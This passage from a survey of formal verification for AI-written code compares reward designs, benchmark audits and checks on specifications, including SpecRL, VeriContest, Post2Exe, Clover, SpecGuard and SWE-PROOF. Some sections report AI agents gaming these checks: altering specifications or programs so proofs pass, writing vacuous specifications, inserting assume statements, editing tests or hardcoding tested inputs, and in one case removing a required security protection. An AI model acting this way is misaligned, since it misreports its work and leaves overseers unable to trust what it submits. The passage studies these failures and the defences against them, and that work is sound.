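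| Input | Real output | Altered output | Rejected by "no element exceeds `m`", non-empty arrays only | Rejected by both postconditions of `Largest`, non-empty arrays only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | No | Yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | No | Yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| [] | −1 | 99 | No | No |

The first specification scores 1/4 and the second 3/4. To reject all four, a specification must also cover the empty array. The fractional score gives the model credit for each improvement, whereas the subset reward is all or nothing.

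The full reward has four stages, each available only if the previous one succeeds. A candidate gets 0.05 if the system can extract Dafny code from the answer, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more according to the share of wrong outputs its specification rejects. Without a further rule, `ensures true` could score 0.50 by verifying, while a meaningful specification that the model couldn't quite prove would score only 0.20, so training would favour the vacuous specification. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero for all four stages to any answer that has a vacuous specification, contains an `assume` statement, or changes the program.

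They tested the main stages by removing them from the training of a 1.5B model. Training without the wrong outputs lowered the average share of wrong outputs that the model's specifications rejected on new programs from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for verification raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning, as the model had learned to write specifications that were often too strict to prove. The two rewards work together because the reward for rejecting wrong outputs makes specifications stricter, while the reward for verification keeps them provable but would, on its own, make them too weak.

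A 7B model trained on the full reward verified 16.8% of the test programs within eight samples, compared with 14.2% for a model trained with a reward in the style of Re:Form and 11.2% for their common starting point. It also rejected more wrong outputs, though it had trained on that measure. Its better result on the reference test is stronger evidence, because that was the measure the Re:Form-style model had trained on. Huang and colleagues think stronger specifications help programs verify because a weak specification for a function can make its callers unprovable.

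The difference is clear in `findItem`, a function that reports whether a list contains a name. The reference specification required the name to be in the list if the function returned true, but set no condition for a result of false. It rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The Re:Form-style model added a condition about the first element, which was enough to exceed the reference and earn full reward, but its specification rejected only five of the eight. The model trained on wrong outputs wrote the complete condition, and its specification rejected all eight.

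Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a dozen or so wrong outputs per program cannot prove that a specification is complete. A more fundamental limit is that the reward measures how closely the specification describes the code, because the "real" output comes from running the program. If a faulty maximum function always returned the first element, the best possible specification would describe that behavior. Such training is useful for documenting code that people already trust, but it cannot supply an independent completion criterion for new code.

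### Partial credit and larger models

Two experiments from late 2026 again use fixed specifications. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, trained a 32B model to repair failed Verus proofs for existing programs. Any change to the code or specification earns zero reward, so the model cannot exploit a weak specification by writing a useless program.

Even in this narrow task, a pass-or-fail reward helped only a little. It raised the average success rate on seven benchmarks from 50.5% to 53.7%, and the rate fell on one of them. Sun and colleagues then gave extra reward for invariants that appear in a known proof, and for stating them in a useful order. In a binary search, for example, the model should state that the search limits stay inside the array before it makes any claim about the elements beyond those limits. The extra rewards raised the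 average to 61.6%, more than five points above Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, applied a similar idea to vericoding, with models of up to 35 billion parameters. The model works for up to 20 turns with access to a live verifier. Its score depends mainly on the weighted share of proof obligations it has discharged, and an integrity check takes precedence over the verifier:

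| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete but honest proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Something assumed that needed proof | −2 or less |

An honest failure always scores higher than a dishonest success, and a bypass scores lower than giving up. The system counts the obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy ones such as `invariant true`.

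On held-out DafnyBench tasks where the 35B model had to write both program and proof, its success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With an otherwise identical pass-or-fail reward, it reached only 71.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, where a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from. This can't fully explain the gap, because the untrained model had a similar success rate on the task of adding only the proof, yet the two rewards led to final success rates within two points of each other. All these figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same held-out tasks.

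The integrity check is stricter than Tan's, but it makes the same comparison with the given specification. On Cowbell Packing, `result := 0` would earn the maximum score of 3.

Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment that separated the proof from the useful work. The model had to fix a reported problem in a real Python project and also write and verify a small program that captures the required behaviour. The verifier checked only the small program. The fix's part of the reward came from the project's own tests, which the model never saw. Before training, the small program verified in 76.1% of episodes and the fix passed its tests in 59.6%, so in at least 16.5% of episodes the small program verified but the fix failed.

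Training raised both figures, to 88.1% and 72.5%, when a second model helped with the proofs. Without that help, verification still improved, but the success rate of the fixes showed no reliable upward trend.

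## Audits of specifications and accepted proofs

Most success rates in the previous sections count what a verifier accepted. Someone has to read the accepted files or run the programs to find out whether the accepted code does what was intended.

Bursuc and colleagues audited successful solutions from their vericoding benchmark. For each language and each source of tasks, they read five chosen at random to look for cheating, and found none beyond what their filter already blocked. But about 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task, so roughly a quarter of the accepted solutions completed a different task from the one intended.

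These percentages are rough because the sample has about 120 solutions, from eight sources in each of three languages, and each source has equal weight even though the smallest has 58 tasks and the largest more than 600. The sample also contains only solved tasks. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably less common among the unsolved tasks.

Many of the weak specifications were in Verus because of translation errors. Some BigNum tasks, for example, no longer matched their Dafny originals. In Lean, some weak specifications came from the original benchmarks. In Dafny, the inspectors recorded no problems except redundant lemmas, and they considered it correct for a model to give a trivial solution to a weak specification. Bursuc and colleagues had also asked a language model to compare each translation with its source, but some bad translations evidently remained.

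They point out that a faulty specification still makes a valid vericoding task, just not the intended one. This is a fair defence of the benchmark as a measure of proving ability, but it would not help a client who needed the original task done.

### Accepted programs with no postcondition

In vericoding the postconditions are at least present in the file. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined a pipeline in which nobody supplies them. Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula had proposed it in 2025. A model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it and then compiles it to Python, and the user never sees the Dafny code. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote ten programs for every problem in three Python benchmarks. They measured three levels:

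1. Dafny accepts the program.
2. The program has at least one `ensures` clause.
3. At least one `ensures` clause mentions a predicate or function from a separate specification file.

| Benchmark | Programs that Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs tied to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
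| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these programs, as with `ensures true`, Dafny proved nothing about the answer. Consistent with this, 106 of the 1,625 accepted HumanEval programs failed the benchmark's basic tests, and at least 355 failed a more thorough set. On LiveCodeBench, 38% of the accepted programs that reached the tests failed them.

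The 94.7% figure reflects the prompt, so it does not mean that 94.7% of AI-written proofs are empty. The researchers copied the prompt word for word from the original work. The model followed the prompt's example method, which has no postcondition and states the expected results in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage, not the pipeline itself.

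The third level also needs care, because it tests only whether a postcondition refers to something in another file. `Largest` would fail because its two postconditions are written out in full and mention no named predicate, even though together they determine the answer completely. A predicate that is always true would pass. One of the paper's examples has a predicate that is supposed to describe the correct maximum but accepts any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies it and passes all three levels.

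The researchers' own pipeline, VCG, has separate agents for planning, specifying, programming and proving, and it rejects any component that fails the third level. Before they added this rule, about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted would have failed it. With the rule in place, they ran VCG on two Rust benchmarks and then applied hidden tests to the programs whose every component was verified:

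| Benchmark | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause of these failures, but the experiment does not establish how many they caused. A program could also fail because of the translation from Dafny to Rust, a fault in the code that runs the tests, a wrong test, or a time limit. Vempaty and colleagues therefore call the failure rate a proxy for how well the specifications matched the requirements.

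### Faulty statements in formal mathematics

Few people have read the statements in benchmarks for theorem provers as closely as the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was a clean completion criterion. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean mathematics benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a machine-checked certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

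Neither number is an error rate, because the versions overlap, many warnings are false alarms, and 199 of the 398 certified defects are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. Still, the kinds of mistake are relevant to program specifications. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and division by zero gives 0. If a specification uses natural numbers and requires a program to return `stock - orders`, the program must return 0 when there are more orders than stock, and a proof will confirm that it does. Someone who wanted to know the shortfall would have to notice the problem by reading the specification.

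Other statements had lost part of their meaning. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version kept only the inequality. An early statement in the benchmark CombiBench had contradictory hypotheses, so any conclusion followed from them, just as any program satisfies `requires false`.

Such defects can raise or lower a benchmark score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects by hand. The originals were impossible to prove, and two provers had solved none of them. After the correction, one prover solved three and the other solved two. But pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a repaired version of the benchmark ProofNet, whose original had several statements that were too weak. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the individual statements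 are sound.

Language models helped find the mistakes but could not reliably confirm them. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A person would have to read about four flagged cases to find one real error, which is worthwhile if the alternative is to read every case.

### Frozen specifications and lists of assumptions

The simplest defence is to stop the worker from changing the specification. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) shows why an instruction alone is not enough. The current version of the benchmark has 1,006 competition problems in Verus. In one task, the model receives a specification and a correct program and may only add the proof. Altered specifications or programs still made up 36.0% of GPT-5.5's failures, 29.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 26.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The researchers don't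 report how many of these changes made the proof easier. Some may have been careless, but comparing the output with the original catches them whether or not they were deliberate.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* describes one of the strictest procedures so far for accepting proofs. The researchers translated the programs and specifications into Lean theorems, which agents then had to prove. A proof counts only if the theorem and the generated code around it match the originals byte for byte. Lean's output must also show that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which excludes `sorry`. The system then rechecks every accepted proof from scratch in a clean copy of the project.

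Under these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems in about 35 hours for $1,792. The comparison with GPT-5.5's 14% in Verus is uneven, since GPT-5.5 had a single attempt and Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times. But Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when it worked in Verus with up to ten attempts. Proofs of this size are no longer the main obstacle, so the main doubt is now about the specifications.

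The translation into Lean required restating every specification, and freezing the restated versions preserves any mistakes in them. The researchers could run 658 of the restated specifications on the benchmark's correct and incorrect outputs, and all passed. An agent compared another 169 with the originals one by one. For two more, the researchers checked every answer the restated version accepted. They reviewed a sample of 40 from the remaining 178.

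They found no errors, which is reassuring, but the evidence is weaker for the groups they only sampled. In the larger of these, they reviewed 20 of 134 specifications. If 13 of the 134 had been wrong, a random sample of 20 would still have missed all of them about 11% of the time.

The other common defence is to list what a proof may assume, such as Lean's three standard axioms. In Verus, an auditor can search the file for statements such as `assume`, or use `--no-cheating`, which rejects those statements and any functions that Verus would otherwise trust without checking their bodies.

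Accepted proofs need to be checked for assumptions because the verifier's summary doesn't count them as errors. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) had Claude specify and verify a doubly linked list in Rust, a structure in which every element points to both its neighbours. The final result was "45 verified, 0 errors", but the file still contained 11 `assume` statements.

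The file started with 75 such statements, and the researchers were working to remove them, not using them to cheat. The remaining 11 all concern the same step, which connects the chain of pointers to the abstract sequence that describes the list's contents. Users care about that sequence, so the unproved part matters more than its small share of the file suggests. Reporting the number of assumptions next to the number of verified functions would have made this gap visible. The safe rule for a completion criterion is to require either zero assumptions or a person's approval of each one beforehand.

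Checking a proof against a list of permitted axioms catches an assumption made inside the proof. It misses a contradiction among the hypotheses, as in CombiBench, because the hypotheses are part of the statement and the proof can be free of forbidden axioms.

### Running a postcondition on wrong answers

SpecRL, the training method described earlier, rewarded specifications for rejecting wrong answers. Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, which uses the same idea to find weak postconditions. It turns a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that checks whether the postcondition holds for a given input and proposed output. The researchers run this program on correct and incorrect outputs.

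The correct outputs come from reference programs that the competition websites had already accepted. This avoids SpecRL's reliance on the output of a possibly faulty program. The incorrect outputs come from three sources:

1. A language model writes five subtly broken versions of the reference program. The researchers keep a version only if it passes some of the tests and fails others.
2. A tool makes small mechanical changes to the program, such as swapping an operator.
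3. A script alters the correct outputs directly, for instance by adding one to a number or reversing a list.

The median problem has 2,610 incorrect outputs. In one problem, a program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The original specification had rules for entries of −1 and for entries of zero or more, but it did not exclude other negative numbers, so it accepted [−9, −8]. The researchers added the missing condition.

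Of the 1,006 specifications, 132 needed correction. The experts found 45 of these when they reviewed the specifications, programs and proofs, spending about seven minutes on each problem. Post2Exe later exposed 60, so even people with a strong background in formal methods had missed many weak postconditions. A separate review of preconditions found another 14.

The last 13 came from the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe can't convert. Many of these apply to infinitely many values, which a program cannot test one by one. They are also more common among hard problems. Two experts reviewed each one and initially disagreed on 21. One disputed specification was for a program that works out how many burgers of two kinds would use up all the tomato and cheese slices. It required a solution to exist if the program returned two numbers. But it did not require the program to return two numbers whenever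 a solution existed, so the program could return an empty list instead.

Post2Exe can also catch a failure that a proof and ordinary tests both miss. Xie and colleagues asked models to write the specification, the program and the proof for the list-position problem. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program but proved only that the result has two entries. Verus accepted the proof, and the program passed every test. GPT-5.5 wrote a far better specification but couldn't complete the proof. A system that keeps whatever verifies and passes the tests would choose Claude's nearly empty specification over GPT-5.5's.

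This seems to be common. In the VCG experiment, 1,316 programs for VeriContest problems were fully verified and passed the hidden tests. When Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full evaluation, including Post2Exe, only 535 (40.7%) passed. The evaluation requires preconditions to be logically equivalent to the reference, so a program can fail because its specification covers more inputs than necessary. Even so, a correct program often came with a proof of something other than the task. This mismatch does little harm while the program stays the same, but if someone later introduces a bug, the verifier may still accept the program.

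Like SpecRL's reward, Post2Exe reveals a weak postcondition only if somebody has generated a wrong answer that the postcondition accepts.

### Checking code, specification and description against each other

Post2Exe needs a trusted program to supply the correct answers. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a check for cases where none is available. A candidate consists of a program, a specification and a description in ordinary language. The idea is that if all three describe the same behaviour, a model should be able to rebuild any one of them from either of the others.

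Dafny first verifies the program. GPT-4 then attempts five reconstructions, and each must match the original:

| GPT-4 receives | GPT-4 writes | Test for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Program | Same outputs on five inputs |
| Description | Program | Same outputs on five inputs |
| Description | Specification | Dafny proves the two specifications equivalent |
| Specification | Description | GPT-4 judges the meaning |
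| Program | Description | GPT-4 judges the meaning |

Clover's running example is almost the same as `Largest`. GPT-4 read "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a" and wrote both postconditions, and Dafny proved them equivalent to the originals. If the original specification had not required `m` to be in the array, the equivalence proof would have failed and Clover would have rejected the candidate.

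Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs, each with four faulty variants that Dafny accepts. With up to ten runs of each check, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs (87%) and none of the 240 faulty ones. In an existing set of 50 Dafny programs translated from Python by hand, it rejected nine of the 33 within its scope, and six of those nine were faulty. In five of the six, the description contradicted the precondition, and in the other, the postcondition was trivially weak.

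The most useful check rebuilds the specification from the description, because Dafny compares the results exactly. It rejected all 60 variants in which only the specification was weakened. When the researchers also weakened the description in the same way, it rejected 30 of the 60, and other checks had to catch the rest. GPT-4 compared descriptions less reliably, often overlooking missing or added information unless the two texts directly contradicted each other.

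These are small programs, and the method requires a description that determines a single output for every input. Of the 50 translated programs, 17 were out of scope, mostly because they used helper functions. If the same model writes all three parts and then rebuilds them, it can misread the request in the same way every time. The parts will then agree, and Clover will not detect the error.

Here is how the four defences would handle five possible faults in `Largest`:

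| Fault | Frozen specification | Ban on assumptions | Tests with wrong outputs | Consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An `assume` replaces part of the proof | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it only if the program gives a wrong output on a sample input |
| The worker deletes `m in s` | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the description is precise |
| `m in s` was missing from the start | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the description is precise |
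| The program is correct but far too slow | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The client wanted the number furthest from zero but asked for the largest | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Freezing the specification and banning assumptions take almost no effort and give definite answers, so there is little reason to leave them out. To catch the last two faults, somebody has to write down a time limit or ask the client what the program is for.

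### Proving that a task is broken before work starts

A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. Vero's audit route lets an agent prove this while it works. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) try to detect this before the agent starts, for ordinary coding tasks that come with a description and tests instead of a formal specification. When the description and tests conflict, agents rarely report the problem. They more often edit the tests or write code that recognises the tested inputs. In one case, a corrupted test led an agent to remove a security protection that the description required.

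SpecGuard works in three steps:

1. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended result.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right.
3. A third agent connects the two, and Lean checks whether they disagree.

Suppose the description asks for the largest element and a faulty test demands 5 for the list [5, 3, 7]. The Lean function returns 7. Since 7 is not 5, no program f can meet both demands:

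¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f).

Lean can prove this by simple calculation. The first agent must not see the tests, because it might then build the faulty requirement into the intended behaviour, and the conflict would disappear.

The resulting certificate proves that the two translations conflict, but this means the original task is broken only if both translations are faithful. The researchers examined 60 certified conflicts by hand and judged 52 of the formalizations faithful, two weak and six spurious.

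For the main experiment, they altered the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in Python projects, so that the tests contradicted the descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that takes the majority vote of five language-model verdicts. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks flagged | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Broken tasks declared free of conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
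| Broken tasks left undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| Unaltered tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The paper emphasizes that SpecGuard misses almost five times fewer conflicts than the judge, which is true if a miss means declaring a broken task free of conflict. However, the judge flagged slightly more of the broken tasks. SpecGuard's main advantages are that it can leave a case undecided and that most of its positive verdicts come with a proof. It certified 51.1% of the broken tasks with such proofs. With Claude Fable 5, it flagged a larger share (72.8%) but did not certify more.

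Whoever runs the agent must choose how to handle undecided tasks. Holding them back along with the flagged ones would stop about 92% of the broken tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. Some tasks ought to remain undecided, because in 51 of the 349 the altered test concerned behaviour that is not in the description.

Most errors came from the translations. The researchers traced 99 wrong verdicts and found that 69% arose in the step that connects the intended behaviour to the tests, and none in Lean's proof checking. Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from recent GitHub projects, without choosing ones that would be easy to formalize. SpecGuard flagged nine of these, eight with a Lean certificate. It classified one as free of conflict and left the other twelve undecided.

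## Experiments comparing proofs with tests and given specifications with self-written ones

Most programmers consider a bug fixed when the project's tests pass, so proofs are worth the extra work only if they catch mistakes that the tests miss. This is hard to measure because ordinary software rarely has formal specifications. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds them to 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for quality. Each issue came with a description, the developers' fix, and tests hidden from the agent. For each issue, the researchers had agents write a specification, a program that meets it, and a proof.

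### A plotting bug with a formal specification

One of the issues concerns the plotting library matplotlib, which cut off parts of certain histograms. It calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points, so some of the real points fell outside. The new specification describes the smallest box around all the points. For the right edge, `xmax`, it requires that

every point (x, y) has x ≤ xmax, and some point has x = xmax.

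These are the two postconditions of `Largest`, applied to the points' x-coordinates. The other three edges have matching pairs. If there are no points, the program must return no box.

The fix calls an existing function that samples the points. Verifying every function that a fix calls, directly or indirectly, would be far too much work, so the researchers describe each unchanged function with an axiom, which the proof assumes to be true. Here the axiom is that in "keep everything" mode, the function returns exactly the points it received, in the same order. An axiom can leave out most of what a function does, as long as it is true and sufficient for the proof.

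For each issue, one program in the verifier's language mirrors the developers' fix and must verify against the specification, while another mirrors the original bug and must fail. This rules out `ensures true`, which both programs would satisfy, but not every weak specification. If the matplotlib specification did not require a point on each edge of the box, the buggy program would still fail because its box is too small, but a program that made every box one unit too wide would verify.

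The researchers built all 500 issues in three systems: Lean; Nagini, an SMT-based verifier for Python; and Velvet, a small language inside Lean that also uses an SMT solver. As a control, they wrote a fourth version of each specification in structured English, which no verifier can check.

### Trying to break the specifications

An issue entered the benchmark only after passing a series of gates. To pass the mutation gate, a specification had to make the verifier reject at least 80% of mutants, which are copies of the correct program with one operator changed. Over the 500 issues and a later extension, verifiers accepted only 211 of 25,457 mutants. An accepted mutant can be harmless. In the matplotlib program, for example, replacing `<` with `<=` in a comparison still gives the right box.

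Other gates use language models as attackers. One attacker tries to write a program that any reader of the issue would call wrong but that still verifies. Post2Exe looks for weak postconditions using wrong outputs rather than whole programs. The attackers don't see the developers' fix, and the verifier determines whether an attack worked. Auditors also look for the opposite fault, a correct program that the specification rejects. After a successful attack, the researchers sent the specification back for revision and kept the attacking program as a permanent test. The 500 issues now have 16,118 such test programs, about 11,000 of them wrong, and the verifiers classify all of them correctly.

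Further checks look for proof bypasses such as `sorry`, and for specifications that give away the fix to the agent under test.

Checking the released programs and proofs against their specifications took 8.4 hours of prover time in total. Checking the specifications themselves, by running test programs against them, took 87 hours, about ten times as long, even without counting the language models' time.

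### Three links without a proof

A proof in Lean is about a program in Lean, and matplotlib runs Python. Ma and colleagues identify three correspondences that no formal proof can establish:

1. **The specification and the intent.** The issue is in ordinary language, so the researchers can only search for disagreements between it and the specification.
2. **Each axiom and the real function it describes.** They ran the real functions on generated inputs and rejected any axiom that a result contradicted.
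3. **The verified program and the Python patch.** They compared the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs per issue where they could. For Lean and Velvet, an agent first had to translate the verified program into Python, which the researchers consider the weakest link.

An issue in the machine-learning library scikit-learn shows how wide the first gap can be. The report proposed capping a threshold at 1. The developers set it to infinity instead, and the hidden test requires that value. Nobody could have derived that specification from the report.

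### Patches that pass every test

Claude Opus 4.8 first worked on the issues with no specification. Its patches passed all the hidden tests for 425 of the 500 issues (85.0%). An auditing model then searched those patches for further mistakes. A counterexample counted only if Claude's patch failed on it and the developers' fix passed. After this audit, 58.2% of the issues still counted as solved.

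Of the 425 patches that pass every test, 134 are overturned, which is 31.5%. The paper gives this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the drop in percentage points across all 500 issues. The usual summary of "a quarter" is therefore too low.

A patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong, so the audit discards counterexamples about behaviour that the task doesn't require, but someone has to judge what the task requires. The paper is also inconsistent about whether this audit was run. One appendix describes it as not yet run, while the main results and the list of completed runs both include it. A similar audit in another part of the experiment overturned 122 of 421 passing patches (29.0%), so the figure is at least plausible.

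Tests have their own advantage, of course. They caught the slow programs that AxDafny had verified.

### Supplied and self-written specifications

The researchers then varied what the agent received. The formal results below are averages over the three verifiers:

| Specification | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| Formal, written by the agent | 84.8% | 84.7% |
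| Structured English, written by the agent | 84.2% | 57.2% |
| Formal, supplied | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Structured English, supplied | 97.8% | 80.0% |

Supplying a correct formal specification raised the success rate by about ten points, whereas asking the agent to write its own brought no gain.

The last column combines two different checks. In the formal rows, a program had to verify against the specification, and a panel of models had to agree that the Python patch did the same thing. The other rows use the counterexample audit. The 84.7% therefore doesn't show that self-written specifications removed the hidden mistakes, since each program only had to meet the agent's own specification. Ma and colleagues conclude that formal specifications close the gap left by tests and that structured English does not. This is likely true for supplied specifications, because a proof covers every input.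 But the comparison would have been much more convincing if they had also run the counterexample audit on the patches in the formal rows.

The extra information given to the model, rather than the formal notation, seems to account for most of the ten-point gain. The agents that wrote the supplied specifications had seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests. Telling the model only which functions and files to edit raised its success rate to 88.2%. The formal specification added another 6.9 points, but the English version did even better on the hidden tests. For a small number of issues (11 in Lean, 37 in Velvet), the specification had to include something missing from the issue report, such as the infinity in scikit-learn.

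The agents did not cheat by weakening the specifications they received. In the Nagini runs, agents changed the specification's text in almost every submission by reformatting it, renaming variables and adding comments, but at least 99.9% of the original clauses survived. A byte-for-byte comparison, like the one used for the VeriContest theorems, would have rejected nearly every honest submission. Such a comparison works well when the agent has no reason to edit the file that holds the specification.

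Self-written specifications may have failed to help partly because they came too late. In about three quarters of the Nagini runs, the agent started editing the repository before Nagini had verified any program the agent wrote. A specification written after the code can repeat the code's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) calls such a specification "misled" and distinguishes it from one that is merely weak.

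### How many self-written specifications were sound

The researchers also audited the self-written specifications. Three auditors checked each one for five properties: its axioms were true, its preconditions allowed every legitimate input, its postconditions accepted correct programs, its postconditions rejected wrong ones, and it was "faithful", meaning that it covered all the behaviour the issue called for. A specification passed if a majority of the auditors approved all five.

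The paper's abstract gives three figures that seem to conflict: 56% of specifications passed the audit, while 92% failed on unresolved issues and 51% failed on resolved ones. They come from two experiments. For the 56%, the agent wrote only a specification and a program that met it, with no patch. The two failure rates are for specifications that the agent wrote along with a patch. About 85% of those patches resolved their issue, so the overall failure rate was roughly

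0.85 × 51% + 0.15 × 92% ≈ 57%,

and only about 43% passed. The agent may have taken less care when it also had a patch to write. The auditing also differed, at least for Nagini, where a stronger model judged the second set.

In four repeated runs with Nagini, the patch failed to resolve the issue in 2.1% of cases where the specification passed the audit, and in 22.3% of cases where the specification did not pass. A passing specification is therefore a good sign for someone deciding whether to trust a patch, although this may be because easy issues produce both good specifications and good patches.

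Most failures were faithfulness failures, which affected 42.5% of the specifications in the first experiment. The agent usually described the functions it had chosen accurately but omitted others that the fix also needed. A verifier can't detect this because it checks only the functions in the specification.

### Larger changes

The gain from a supplied formal specification disappeared on SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change nine functions on average instead of two. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 61.2% of 242 issues unaided, 56% to 60% with a supplied specification, and about 50% when it had to write its own. The supplied specifications describe little more than one function per issue on average, and Ma and colleagues suggest that these specifications drew the agent's attention to one part of a larger fix.

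Structured English raised the rate to 73.1%. A writer can mention a side requirement in a sentence of English but has to model it in a formal specification. For example, in an issue from the web framework Django, only the English version included the requirement that clearing an identifier must not cause an extra database query.

These issues also give the strongest evidence against relying on tests. The counterexample audit rejected about 106 of the 148 unaided patches that had passed the tests, leaving 17.4% of the issues solved.

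The researchers had started with 266 issues and could not write a useful specification for 22 of them in any of the three systems. Most of the fixes for these 22 issues rename or move code without changing what it computes. The old and new versions satisfy the same specification of inputs and outputs, so it can't serve as the completion criterion, though a simple test for the new name can.

### Turning problem statements into specifications

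Real issues are often vague, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent misunderstood the request or failed to formalize it. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, where the statements are much more precise. The agent only has to write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, not a program or a proof. An extension to Verus then turns the specification into Rust code that can run on examples.

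The examples include the site's official tests and its "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's programs. They fall into four groups:

| Example | Correct verdict | Median number per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept | 97 |
| Invalid input | Reject | 12 |
| Correct output | Accept | 93 |
| Wrong output | Reject | 29 |

A specification must correctly accept or reject every example. With a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Newer models would probably do better. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if only the examples that a specification should accept had counted, so many of its failures came from accepting examples that it should have rejected.

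In one problem, a program receives two numbers, l and r, whose difference is odd. It must split all the whole numbers from l to r into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have a greatest common divisor of 1. GPT-5.3 Codex's postcondition correctly required the pairs to cover the whole range without repeats. For the divisor, it required only this:

```
p.a % 2 != 0 || p.b % 2 != 0
```

The postcondition requires at least one number in each pair to be odd, which rules out a common factor of 2 but no other. For the range from 3 to 6, a competitor's wrong program returned the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6). The postcondition accepts them, although 3 divides both 3 and 6.

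A verifier would accept a wrong program here for every input. Such a program could pair the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Each pair then adds up to l + r, which is odd because r − l is odd, so each pair contains exactly one odd number. The proof would be easy and valid. Pairing consecutive numbers, as in (3, 4) and (5, 6), would have solved the real problem, since they never share a factor larger than 1.

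GPT-5.3 Codex could often solve the problems whose specifications it got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on 187 of these problems that had a single correct output for every input, and it wrote a working Python program for 153 (82%). If it had written the program, the specification and the proof together, correct code could have ended up with a proof that was misleading because the specification was wrong.

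Its results were also inconsistent. Over three attempts per problem, it wrote a correct specification at least once for 75.6% of the problems, but all three times for only 34.8%. Repeated attempts are useful only if the correct specifications can be identified, and the model was not very good at this. When it judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 (26%).

Other specifications were too strict instead. On a problem about counting points inside circles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition so complicated that it rejected correct answers. No correct program could be verified against it, but the failed proofs would at least give someone a reason to recheck the specification.

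### People as judges of specifications

If models can't reliably check specifications, a person has to. Shuvendu Lahiri proposes in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that models turn users' requests into precise statements for people to review. In a promising early result, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. But review helps only if people notice when a postcondition is wrong.

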